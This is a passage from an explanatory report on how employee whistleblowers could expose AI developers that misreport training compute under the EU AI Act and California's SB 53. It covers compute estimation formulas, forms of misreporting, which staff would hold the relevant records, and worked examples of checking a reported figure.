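# Employee whistleblowing as a way to detect misreported AI training compute

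## Training compute reports and how they can be false

Employee whistleblowing is one way for a regulator to learn that an AI developer has misreported the computation used to train a model. Some recent AI laws apply only to models that took a very large amount of computation to train, and usually only the developer knows the amount. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, took roughly 4 x 10^25 FLOP.

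A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the approach because compute correlates with a model's capabilities and with the risks it may pose. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, added some practical advantages. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, outsiders can check it, at least in principle, and because compute costs money, a threshold picks out the developers with the most resources. Hardly any outsiders check the figure in practice, however. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures from the developers themselves. None had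 an independent technical means of checking that a figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N x L x H x U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak speed the run achieves. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. No run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier step. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. So someone who knows the chips and dates exactly, but not the utilisation, can still be wrong about the compute by a factor of three. A cloud company that rents out the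 chips is in roughly this position. Ansari points out that its billing records already include chip types and chip-hours. Those records don't cover a developer's own data centres, though, or combine the parts of a run that the developer has split between several providers.

The second estimate starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 x P x D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to pass one token forward through the model and about four for the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, where each token passes through only some parts of the network, P includes only the parameters used for each token.

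The two formulas are useful as a check on each other because they draw on different records, which different people tend to keep. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both results, since a wide gap between them would be a reason to investigate. A small gap means little, because the result can vary slightly with what is counted. For Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, and a fuller count that allows for the model's handling of long texts gives 4.06 x 10^25.

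### Who must be told

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, ties several legal duties to training compute. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.

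The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how providers should estimate and report training compute. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Providers should make their first estimate before the main training run begins, because they have to allocate the chips by then anyway. The notification should state the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

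Article 53 separately requires providers to keep technical documentation. Annex XI, in the EU AI Act's *AI Act Documents*, lists the required contents, including the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption. The duty also covers general-purpose models below the 10^25 threshold, except some open-source ones. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers give this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for these models, only on request. A false figure that keeps a model under the threshold may therefore stay in the developer's files for years without a regulator reading it. The AI Office has been able to demand the documentation since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that an inaccurate answer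 to a request can itself lead to a fine.

California's SB 53, by contrast, uses training compute only to determine which developers it covers and does not require them to report a compute figure to anyone. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer with duties under the law. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report with its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments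 of catastrophic risk, but they do not have to include training compute either.

In California, therefore, there will often be no false figure to expose. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a lie about compute might sometimes count as one. But a developer is more likely to violate the law by omission, passing 10^26 but acting as if it had not. An insider would then have to show that the developer crossed the threshold, without an official filing to check against. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and outsiders have only public information to go on. The legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a review of the definitions, due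 by 1 January 2027, must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### Three kinds of misreporting

A developer can mislead an authority about training compute by hiding a run, understating the compute used in a declared run, or labelling training as something else. Different evidence would expose each of these.

If a developer conceals a training run, the authority has nothing to check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding such runs as a separate problem from checking declared activity. It requires accounting for all the time on known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden ones. Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection among the few available methods, along with identity checks on cloud customers, a register of large computing clusters, and inference from a model's test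 scores. Whether a secret run is unlawful depends on the jurisdiction. The AI Act's duties fall on providers that put a model on the EU market, which according to the European Commission includes some internal use, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells. A research model that never leaves the laboratory may therefore not require notification in the EU, but under California law the same run makes its owner a frontier developer on the day training starts.

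A developer can understate its training compute by lowering one of the terms in the formulas. Utilisation is the most convenient term to lower because outsiders know least about it, but a developer could also leave out some weeks of the run or some of the tokens. Developers gain most when a model is just over the threshold, because the false figure takes it out of the regime altogether. They gain less when a model is further above it. A provider may argue that such a model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission takes into account how far over the threshold the model is. A provider that used 8 x 10^25 FLOP could argue this more easily if it reported 1.2 x 10^25.

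The number of models near the threshold depends on where it is set. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues had already recommended 10^26. A leading laboratory could not credibly claim that its flagship model was under 10^25. Smaller developers are probably more tempted to underreport, as are large developers with second-tier models.

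Relabelling is harder to detect because the developer can report its total compute accurately while putting part of it in the wrong category. The Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data (training text written by another model). They exclude evaluations, safety testing, exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 answers to each of a million problems and trains on the best ten for each. Under the guidelines, all 100 count. If the developer records the other 90 as a failed experiment, the reported figure omits most of the compute used to generate the data, and only someone who knows what the work was for could tell.

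### Honest error and permitted choices

A figure can be wrong without being false in the sense that matters here. The guidelines allow any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that honestly estimates 8 x 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 x 10^25, which is over the threshold but within the margin. Simple mistakes can cause larger errors. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an engineer who multiplies the 16-bit peak speed by a utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak will report about half the true amount.

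The rules also permit developers to leave some compute out of their reports. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission's guidelines let it exclude all the compute used to train the larger one. It may also exclude reward models, which score a model's answers during training. An employee who adds up the compute for the whole project could therefore easily get twice the official figure even if the developer has broken no rules. SB 53 has no comparable list of exclusions, so the same model can have a different defensible figure in each jurisdiction. Specialists also disagree about how to count a model built from several existing ones. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, though they concede that this could let developers hide compute, while the Commission counts the training of all of them.

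The words "best judgement" make the offence depend on what the developer believed. Even a careful outside estimate is poor evidence of that belief. An internal planning document with a higher figure than the notification is much better evidence, and it is the sort of document that employees see but regulators do not.

### Whistleblowers as a means of detection

An insider is anyone who learns of the facts through work, including contractors and the staff of suppliers such as cloud companies. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to the employer, a public authority or the public. The employer can correct an honest mistake quickly, but can also conceal the problem. A report to a public authority is called an external report, and the authority can demand documents and impose penalties. The public, usually reached through a journalist, can apply pressure but cannot compel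 an answer. The choice of audience also affects the whistleblower's legal position. For example, SB 53's own protections cover reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but do not name the press as a recipient.

A regulator can reasonably judge whistleblowing by the same standards as a medical test. It should catch most cases of misreporting, raise few false alarms, and do so early enough for the regulator to act.

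Because most compute figures are presumably honest, even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. If five of 100 declarations were false, a detector that caught three of them and wrongly flagged one in twenty of the honest ones would produce three true alarms and about five false ones. Rules that let developers exclude some compute from their declarations are an obvious source of false alarms, since an employee may see the full total without knowing the rules for what counts.

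Insiders start with a timing advantage. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final training run, and the run usually lasts two to four months. If an insider reports before or during the run, the authority can still insist on a risk assessment before release. A report a year later can support a fine, or in a serious case an order to withdraw the model, but by then people have been using it for months.

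The share of real cases that whistleblowers expose is the hardest of the three to estimate, and a regulator needs it even when no reports arrive. A year without reports is good evidence of compliance if insiders would expose nine false declarations in ten, but almost no evidence if they would expose only one in ten. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends heavily on how many people a violation has to involve and how loyal those people are.

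## Which employees would know that a compute report is false

An employee can recognise a false compute report only if they know both how much compute the developer used and what it told the authority. Many employees know something about the compute, but far fewer read the company's filings, and those who do usually work in a different department from the people who ran the training.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 x 10^25 FLOP and wants to report less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. The run achieved 45% utilisation, but a senior engineer tells the compliance officer that it achieved 20%, which is low but still within the usual range. With the correct number of chips and the correct dates, the formula then gives 8.9 x 10^24 FLOP, and the compliance officer enters this in the technical documentation. Dozens of researchers and engineers saw the true utilisation during the run,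 but they never see the documentation, and the compliance officer has no reason to doubt the 20%. Only the senior engineer knows that the report is false.

Sometimes an employee can find out from public information what the company has told the authorities. SB 53 requires no compute figure, so someone who knows that a newly released model took more than 10^26 operations need only check whether the company has published a transparency report for it. In the EU, Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to business confidentiality. If a model took more than 10^25 operations and is not on the list, an employee has reason to ask why, though the Commission may have accepted an argument that the model poses no systemic risk. The list would not reveal that a company had notified the Commission of a model but understated its compute. People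 who work on a concealed run may not realise that the company is hiding it, since most engineers would assume that the legal department had reported it.

### Roles and records

Job titles differ between companies, and in a small one the same person may do several of these jobs. A typical division looks like this:

| Role | Records seen in ordinary work | What the records could expose | What the person would probably not know |
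|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Model size, number of training tokens, experiment plans, internal write-ups | Relabelling; an understated figure; a concealed run they work on | The reported figure; the compute other teams used |
| Infrastructure engineers, who keep a run going across thousands of chips | Utilisation dashboards, job settings, logs of crashes and restarts | An understated figure, especially one based on false utilisation or missing weeks; a concealed run they work on | The reported figure; which jobs the rules count |
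| Cluster operators, who share out chips between teams | Job schedules, chip-hours per project, records of failed machines | A concealed run on a known cluster; missing weeks | The reported figure; the real purpose of a job |
| Finance and procurement staff | Chip orders, cloud invoices, electricity bills, project budgets | A concealed run or cluster; a large understatement | Whether the chips trained a model, served customers or stood idle |
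| Compliance staff | The report, its drafts, the inputs from other teams, letters to and from the authority | An understated figure or relabelling, if they can compare the inputs with original records | Whether the inputs are true; runs that nobody mentioned to them |
| Cloud providers' staff | Chip types, chip-hours, dates, support requests | A concealed run on rented chips; missing weeks | What the customer ran; chips the customer owns or rents elsewhere |
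| Data centre contractors | Building plans, power and cooling capacity, power readings, maintenance logs | A hidden data centre | What the chips compute and, often, for whom |
| Chip and equipment suppliers | Orders, delivery addresses, serial numbers, warranty claims | A hidden cluster | When and how hard the chips run; whether the buyer resold them |

Training researchers are the best witnesses to relabelling because they know why the company ran each job. Suppose a developer reports the compute used to generate rejected synthetic-data answers as a failed experiment. The cluster's logs record a large generation job but not its purpose, while the researcher who wrote the rule for choosing answers knows that the rejected ones were part of making the data. But researchers often know only their own stage of the work. One team may train the model on general text, another produce synthetic data,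 and another run reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Each team can know how much compute it used while only the people in a few planning meetings know the total.

Infrastructure engineers are responsible for utilisation and spend much of their time trying to raise it, since a run at 45% needs less than half the chip-hours of the same run at 20%. The whole team will have argued over the true figure for months, so any member who sees the compute report can easily recognise a false one.

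Cluster operators see jobs that most researchers have never heard of. When one job takes 10,000 chips for two months, other teams wait longer for theirs and start asking questions. The developer can give the job a dull name, but it cannot easily hide the job's size from the people who allocate the chips. Operators are less likely to detect relabelling, because they get the job's name from its owner. If the owner calls a training run an evaluation, the operator will record it as one.

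Finance staff can sometimes notice a false label without seeing a log, because the cost makes no sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. They also suggest that auditors could check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. A company could forge the documents, but it would need help from people who might then report it. However, an invoice for chips doesn't show how they are used, and a company that buys them for training may later use them to answer customers' questions.

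Compliance staff are the only group in the table whose ordinary work includes the reported figure. They depend on other teams for the inputs, so a careful liar can deceive them, as in the example above. They have a better chance of noticing a false report when the figure changes between drafts. A compliance officer may have a draft from before the main run that gives 1.4 x 10^25, a later one that gives 9.6 x 10^24, and a message that an executive sent between the two. Lawyers who review the filing, including those at outside firms, may see the same sequence. The estimate can fall for an innocent reason, such as a shortened run, but these people can at least ask what happened.

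The staff of outside companies matter most when a developer hides an entire data centre. A developer could build one under water to keep it out of satellite images, but as Baker and colleagues point out, it might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and that company's employees would then know about the site. Building underground or disguising the facility would also take more accomplices than ordinary construction. Splitting a training run across many small sites makes inspections harder, but insiders could still expose the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on whistleblowers to report training runs over the agreed limit and newly made AI chips diverted from monitoring. A supplier's sales and delivery staff would be the obvious people to notice missing chips.

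Most of these outsiders see only a small part of the work, though. An electrician can tell that a data centre draws 100 megawatts, but that doesn't show whether it trains models or serves customers, because either use can draw that much. Few electricians have heard of a compute threshold. These companies' headcounts also overstate how many people could detect a false report. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, has around 100,000 employees, according to Baker and colleagues, and nearly all of them know nothing about any particular customer's training run.

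### Which violations need the most people

Baker and colleagues made their own table of violations and the employees who would have information about them. They were considering international agreements, under which a government might help a company cheat, and activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The table lists more groups of employees for more physical violations.

The table lists three groups who would know about a false declaration: the researchers and engineers who worked on the declared activity, the officials and managers who ordered or coordinated the deception, and "spoofers", the specialists who would have to defeat any technical checks. If a developer makes undeclared use of a known cluster, the staff who oversee or manage it would also know. For an undeclared cluster, the table lists seven groups, adding data centre builders and operators, suppliers, the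 people who design and set up the cluster, and administrative staff in finance, procurement and law.

Under present laws, a false declaration involves even fewer people than the table implies. No independent device measures compute for the EU or California, so the developer needs nobody to spoof one. The managers who ordered the deception are the least likely to report it, which leaves the researchers and engineers, most of whom have not read the declaration. Baker and colleagues note that an employee may be unaware of any violation and still know facts that are inconsistent with what the company declared. They propose letting staff confidentially view the declarations relevant to their own work, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires.

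The compliance staff who prepare the report should be counted among the employees who could know that a declaration is false. Baker and colleagues mention legal staff only in connection with undeclared clusters. That may suit an agreement between states, where much of the evidence would come from devices and inspections. But under a law that relies on a company's written estimate, the person who wrote the estimate is an important witness.

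### How many people work on a model

Baker and colleagues say that large AI projects typically involve hundreds of people, each of whom might be able to report a large violation. They base the estimate on the number of distinct names in the contributor lists that developers publish with their models. Later lists vary even more. The paper on Google's Gemini 2.5 names 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describe two South Korean language models, have far shorter lists.

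| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | no separate figure | 3,295 | Slashdot |
| A.X K1 | 25 | 60 | Cheon and colleagues |
| A.X K2 | no separate figure | 43 | Baek and colleagues |

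These numbers are a poor count of potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues warn that developers do not define contributors consistently and probably leave out many people who could report some violations, such as data centre workers, suppliers' staff and product teams. The GPT-4 figures exclude Microsoft, even though OpenAI thanks Microsoft's Azure cloud division in its paper for help with the infrastructure. The lists also include people who may never have looked at a compute record. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, but that does not imply that he followed the job logs.

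Few contributor lists group people by function. For instance, *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) lists the contributors to a model from the start-up Reflection alphabetically. The A.X K2 list does group them, with 18 people in model engineering, 20 in data engineering, two in computing infrastructure and three in business and compliance. If that division is roughly complete, very few people had both a full view of the machines and a reason to care what the company told an authority. The 20 data engineers are still a useful group, because some of them would know whether the team used or discarded a batch of synthetic text.

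The short lists matter because the smaller developers, which are probably among those most tempted to underreport, may have only about 50 people who know anything about a run. Large developers' second-tier models have longer lists. The list for Gemma 4, part of Google's family of smaller, openly released models, has more than 80 names from A to H alone.

Former employees add to the number of people who might know. By the time the reports came out, ten of the 60 people on the A.X K1 list and five of the 43 on the A.X K2 list no longer had the affiliation they held during the work. People who leave still remember a run but normally lose access to the logs. Someone who left before the company filed its report may know the true compute very well but not know what the company later claimed.

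So it is reasonable to count hundreds of contributors as hundreds of witnesses only for some violations. Nearly everyone who works on a concealed run knows that the run exists, but not that the company hid it. If a company reports a false utilisation figure, one engineer may be the only person who knows both the true figure and the reported one. Relabelling probably falls in between, because someone has to decide how to classify each batch of work and the researchers involved may be asked to go along with it.

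### Compartmentalisation

A developer can further reduce the number of witnesses by compartmentalising work, so that each employee knows only what the job requires. Baker and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of their proposal, because a violator might involve only a small, well-vetted group and keep it under surveillance. They are unsure whether rewards or a stronger safety culture would overcome such a determined effort.

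AI companies already compartmentalise information for ordinary commercial reasons. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*. Staff on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also tightened entry to its data centres. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* added that the system separated even senior staff from one another. The details are uncertain because the story came from several unnamed people close to the company (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

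Tenting probably protects a false figure better than it protects a concealed run. A company cannot train a large model without telling the people who train it, so everyone inside the tent knows about the run. But it can restrict the compute total to five people without slowing the work, and nobody would find this strange in a company that already guards against theft. Tenting also separates the compliance staff from the engineers, who could otherwise discover the discrepancy by talking to each other.

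However, secrets about models do get out. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, drew on more than two dozen sources. Since that many people were willing to talk about the dangers of unreleased models, compartmentalisation evidently hadn't limited all knowledge of them to a few loyal staff. This is encouraging for detecting concealed training runs. It is weaker evidence that employees would recognise false compute figures, because a person can know that a model exists and be alarmed by what it can do without knowing how much compute was used to train it.

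### Automation of engineering work

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could also reduce the number of people who know about a training run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Alphabet said in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. If agents write the training software, monitor the run at night and repair it after a crash, the company needs fewer engineers, and those who remain may read only a summary.

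Automation had not removed people from this work by late 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that Google was automating some components of AI research but that humans remained involved, and it found no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Even in that account, AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the systems that will succeed them, so some scientists still know what the company is training.

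The number of employees who would know that a report is false can fall well before full automation, though, and it need not fall evenly. Debugging is one of the main ways engineers learn how long a run lasted and how well it used the chips. Engineers who hand this work to an agent lose some of that knowledge, even if the company still counts them as involved. But agents usually leave detailed logs, and a single employee with access to them could learn more in an afternoon than a team would once have remembered. Whether automation helps or hurts detection may therefore depend on how many people the company allows to read the logs.

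Baker and colleagues expected automation to weaken the case for relying on insiders, but they argue that some people would remain even if AI could do all the engineering: the organisation's leaders, the workers who build and maintain data centres, and the people who oversee AI systems in use. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Removing that behaviour would then require people who might disclose it.

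The reply is convincing for hidden data centres, which someone has to build, power and repair, but much less so for a false figure about a declared run. The leaders who remain would be the most likely to have ordered the deception, and a maintenance worker who replaces failed chips cannot know that the company reported 20% utilisation when the true figure was 45%.

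## Working out a compute figure from an insider's records

Few insiders know every number in a compute formula, but knowing one or two can be enough to show that a developer's figure is false. In a hypothetical case, a developer tells an authority that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. A cluster operator at the company knows that the run used 30,000 H100 chips for 100 days, and wonders whether the claim is true.

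An H100 peaks at 989 x 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.56 x 10^26 FLOP. The actual total depends on utilisation:

30,000 x 8,640,000 x 989 x 10^12 x 0.40 ≈ 1.03 x 10^26 FLOP

30,000 x 8,640,000 x 989 x 10^12 x 0.35 ≈ 0.90 x 10^26 FLOP

The run crossed the threshold if utilisation averaged more than 39%. Both 35% and 40% are ordinary values for a large run, so the operator cannot tell whether it did from the chips and dates alone.

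### Combining what several insiders know

A finance analyst at the same company sees 72 million chip-hours charged to the run. This matches the operator's figures of 30,000 chips and 2,400 hours, so it doesn't change the compute estimate, but it comes from a separate record and makes the number of chips and the dates harder for the developer to dispute. A data centre contractor's power readings could give similar support. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 30,000 of them draw up to 21 megawatts, plus power for the rest of the servers and cooling.

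An engineer knows that utilisation averaged 41%. With the operator's numbers, that gives 1.05 x 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold.

A researcher can reach a total without knowing anything about the chips. The model has 600 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, so the other formula gives:

6 x 600 x 10^9 x 30 x 10^12 = 1.08 x 10^26 FLOP

The researcher's total also helps check the engineer's utilisation figure. If the run took 1.08 x 10^26 FLOP and the chips could have performed 2.56 x 10^26, utilisation must have been about 42%, which is close to the engineer's 41%. If the result had been 5% or 90%, at least one insider's number would have been wrong. To defend a figure of 0.90 x 10^26, the developer would have to explain why two people with different records both overestimated by about the same amount.

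### A check against Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a historical example, from July 2024, but Meta published enough about the training run to test both calculations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula then gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own total.

Estimating compute from chip-hours is less exact. The model card, reproduced on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%. An insider who knew the chip-hours and assumed 40% would get 4.4 x 10^25 FLOP, about 16% above Meta's figure. The European Commission's guidelines use 50% in their worked examples for models whose developers published only chip-hours. Using 50% here would give 5.5 x 10^25 FLOP, 44% too high.

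The chip-hours match Meta's figure only if utilisation was about 35%. The gap is most likely because Meta measured utilisation while the job was running, whereas the chip-hours include interruptions. Over one 54-day period, the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware faults. Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the share was close to 90%, interruptions would explain most of the gap. Some of the chip-hours may also have been used for fine-tuning after the main run.

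An insider can also get the number of chips wrong. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, but the run never used more than about 16,000, and for one stage Meta reports only 8,192. An operator who counted the whole cluster would have overestimated the compute by at least half. The Commission's guidelines deal with this by applying the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips.

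In the invented case, if the engineer's 41% describes only the time when the job was running, and the job was down for 10 of the 100 days, the engineer's total falls from 1.05 x 10^26 to 0.95 x 10^26 FLOP. Downtime does not affect the researcher's estimate of 1.08 x 10^26 FLOP, because it is based on tokens, not time. The two estimates would then fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and someone would have to find out whether the run processed 30 trillion tokens or was only planned to.

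### Innocent explanations

Besides downtime, there are several reasons why an insider's total can be higher than an honest developer's, and experiments are probably the most common. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI found that most of this spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went on work other than final training runs. A project can therefore use several times as much compute as the run that produced the model. The project total can also grow from one model to the next while the final run shrinks. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but probably used more on its development as a whole. If 12 million of the 72 million chip-hours in the invented case went on experiments, the remaining 60 million give only 0.88 x 10^26 FLOP at the engineer's utilisation figure.

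A developer would usually not need to count a failed run if it abandoned the run and started again from scratch, because the Commission's guidelines exempt work that improved the model only through lessons its staff learned. If the developer instead started the final run from the failed run's saved parameters, it must count the earlier training as well. An insider therefore needs to know what the developer did with a failed run.

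Chips may also have spent part of the period answering users' questions or sitting idle, and job logs usually record this time separately. Erben and colleagues note that the standard utilisation measure does not distinguish between two programs sharing a chip, though they think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs.

People who agree on the hours may still measure utilisation against different peaks. An engineer may remember 41% while the company's technical documentation gives 20.5%. Both figures describe the same speed if the engineer used the H100's 16-bit peak and the company used its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high at 1,979 x 10^12 operations per second, according to Nvidia. An insider can also underestimate compute by assuming the wrong number format. If the run used 8-bit arithmetic and reached 41% of the 8-bit peak, the total was about 2.1 x 10^26 FLOP, twice what the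 engineer calculated.

Some engineers measure training speed against the highest speed that chips reach in practice instead of the theoretical peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how filtering training data affects a model's safety, reported the same speed on H100s as 56% of the theoretical peak and 70% of the practical limit. An engineer in the invented case who used the practical limit would remember 51%, not 41%. Using 51% with the theoretical peak in the formula gives 1.31 x 10^26 FLOP, which makes the violation look much clearer than it is.

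Another difference is recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. Hardware utilisation includes this repeated work, unlike model utilisation. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, cites a run on 6,144 Google chips with hardware utilisation of 57.8% and model utilisation of 46.2%, and attributes the gap partly to recomputation. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out. If the engineer's 41% were hardware utilisation and the gap were proportionally as large, the reportable total would be about 0.84 x 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 does not mention recomputation, so a developer could perhaps defend either total in California.

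The researcher's numbers need the same care, especially for a mixture-of-experts model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large, which uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Someone who knew only the total would get about 4.1 x 10^25 FLOP, roughly 30 times too much. Repeated data causes the opposite error. One model in the Commission's examples trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the calculation should use 10 trillion tokens. A researcher who knew only the size of the dataset would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

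Finally, an insider may have counted work that the EU guidelines exclude, such as training reward models or generating synthetic data that is publicly available. An insider who knows about these exclusions can subtract that compute before reporting. The rules can also add compute to the total. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, so a model whose original run finished at 0.95 x 10^26 FLOP could cross the threshold months later, after most of the people who worked on that run have moved on.

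### Marginal and gross misreporting

In the invented case, a small correction would make the developer right. At 41% utilisation, the total drops below the threshold if 5% of the chip-hours were not used for training, and almost any of the innocent explanations could account for that much.

Now suppose that the cluster operator's records show 180 million chip-hours for the same job, equivalent to 75,000 H100s running for 100 days. The total exceeds 10^26 FLOP if utilisation is above about 16%, and language models usually train at higher utilisation than that. At 41% utilisation, the developer's claim could be true only if at least 62% of the chip-hours were used for something other than training. The table gives totals for H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

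| Chip-hours | Total at 20% utilisation | Total at 40% | Total at 60% | Utilisation needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 72 million | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 39% |
| 120 million | 0.85 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 23% |
| 180 million | 1.28 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 16% |

For the EU's threshold of 10^25, all the chip-hours and totals are one-tenth as large. A developer could reach that threshold with 3,000 H100s in 100 days.

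The operator could make the case for gross misreporting on their own, because the job schedule ties the hours to a single run. A finance analyst who saw 180 million chip-hours for a whole project could not make that case, because final runs account for a minority of development spending and it would be quite normal for 62% of those hours to have gone to other work.

The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows makes small misreporting even harder to prove. Suppose a smaller developer reports 0.90 x 10^25 FLOP, and an engineer and a researcher there calculate 1.05 and 1.08 x 10^25. Their totals are 17% and 20% above the reported figure, and an honest estimate could be that far off. The insiders' method is not much more precise, since a reasonable guess at utilisation produced a 16% error for Llama 3.1. If their records instead gave 2.2 x 10^25, the gap would be almost 150% of the reported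 figure, far outside the margin.

Insiders can detect smaller discrepancies than a regulator who compares a developer's two official estimates. Erben and colleagues say that estimates from hardware and from model size can differ by up to a factor of two even without fraud, and they would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that understated both estimates by 15% would pass that check. An engineer with the real logs might notice, but would have to show that the developer knew the higher figure when it reported the lower one.

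Insiders are therefore much better able to expose large falsehoods than small ones. This is a serious limitation because a developer just above the threshold has the most to gain from a false figure and needs only a small change to get below it. To prove a small falsehood, an insider would probably need records from more than one team, which few people in a compartmentalised company can get.

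## Reporting under California law

Two laws can protect an insider in California who reports a false compute figure. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers employees in every industry who report a suspected breach of law. SB 53 added a chapter to the same code, in force since 1 January 2026, that gives further protection to a smaller group of employees at frontier developers. Neither law protects someone merely because a figure is false, and many false compute figures break no California or federal law.

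### The general whistleblower law

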